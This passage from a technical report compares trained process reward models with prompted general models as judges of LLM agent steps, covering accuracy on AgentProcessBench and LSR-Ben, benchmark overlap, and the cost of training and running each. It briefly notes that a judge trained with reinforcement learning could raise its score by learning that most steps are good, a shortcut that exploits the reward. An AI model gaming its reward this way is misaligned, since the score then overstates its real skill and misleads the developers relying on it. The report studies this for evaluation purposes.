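GPRM is better suited to finished runs than to live ones. For a finished solution, reading ahead adds only about 10 per cent to the number of tokens (word fragments) that the judge processes. When GPRM guides a search, the solving model first has to complete every candidate, which adds 72 per cent. A more serious problem for an agent is that completing eight candidates could mean sending eight emails. GPRM may also be a poor fit for AgentProcessBench, whose instructions forbid judging a step by what happened later.

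### Training on AgentProcessBench's labels

Fan and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on 800 of the 1,000 runs in their own benchmark, using StepAcc as the reward. Its StepAcc on the other 200 runs rose from 55.3 to 74.6 per cent.

The model could have gained 8 of its 19 points just by learning that most steps are good, since a judge that always answers +1 would score about 63 per cent on the full benchmark. The remaining 11 or so points require some ability to tell good steps from bad.

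The test runs also closely resemble the training runs. Five agents attempted every task, so a random split of the runs would put nearly every test task in the training set too. The result therefore shows that a judge can learn to rate more runs of the same kind, which is useful to a developer whose agent does similar work every day. It doesn't show that the judge would be accurate with new tools or a different company's rules.

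### Small trained judges and strong general models

A strong general model is usually still more accurate than a trained judge on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-5 scored 6 points higher than ToolPRM-GRPO on the two new collections, and the best prompted judge on LSR-Ben scored 26 points higher than the best PRM. On AgentProcessBench, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking scored 81.6 per cent without training on the benchmark, 7 points more than the model that Fan and colleagues trained. However, those two scores come from different selections of runs.

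Prompted judges also tend to improve as general models do. Liu and colleagues had ten models judge answers to programming problems and found that the models better at solving problems were mostly better judges. OpenAI's o3 was right 92.9 per cent of the time. Qwen3-8B was right 81.3 per cent of the time with extended reasoning and 69.5 per cent without it.

Small judges are much cheaper to run. Li and colleagues put the cost of ToolPRM at that of its 4-billion-parameter base model, far below the price of the commercial models. The way a judge reads a solution matters as well. Some PRMs score every step in a single reading, while others start again from the beginning for each step. If a solution has n steps of equal length and the problem itself is short, rereading multiplies the amount of text by

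(1 + 2 + … + n) / n = (n + 1) / 2

which is 7.5 for a solution of 14 steps. GPRM-4B, which also writes out its reasoning, processes about 19,000 tokens for each problem.

Training GPRM-4B took 160 GPU-hours on high-end chips, and training GPRM-14B took 960, not counting data preparation. This can be worthwhile for a developer who has to rate millions of similar actions. For a few hundred runs with new tools, prompting a strong model is likely to be both cheaper and more accurate.
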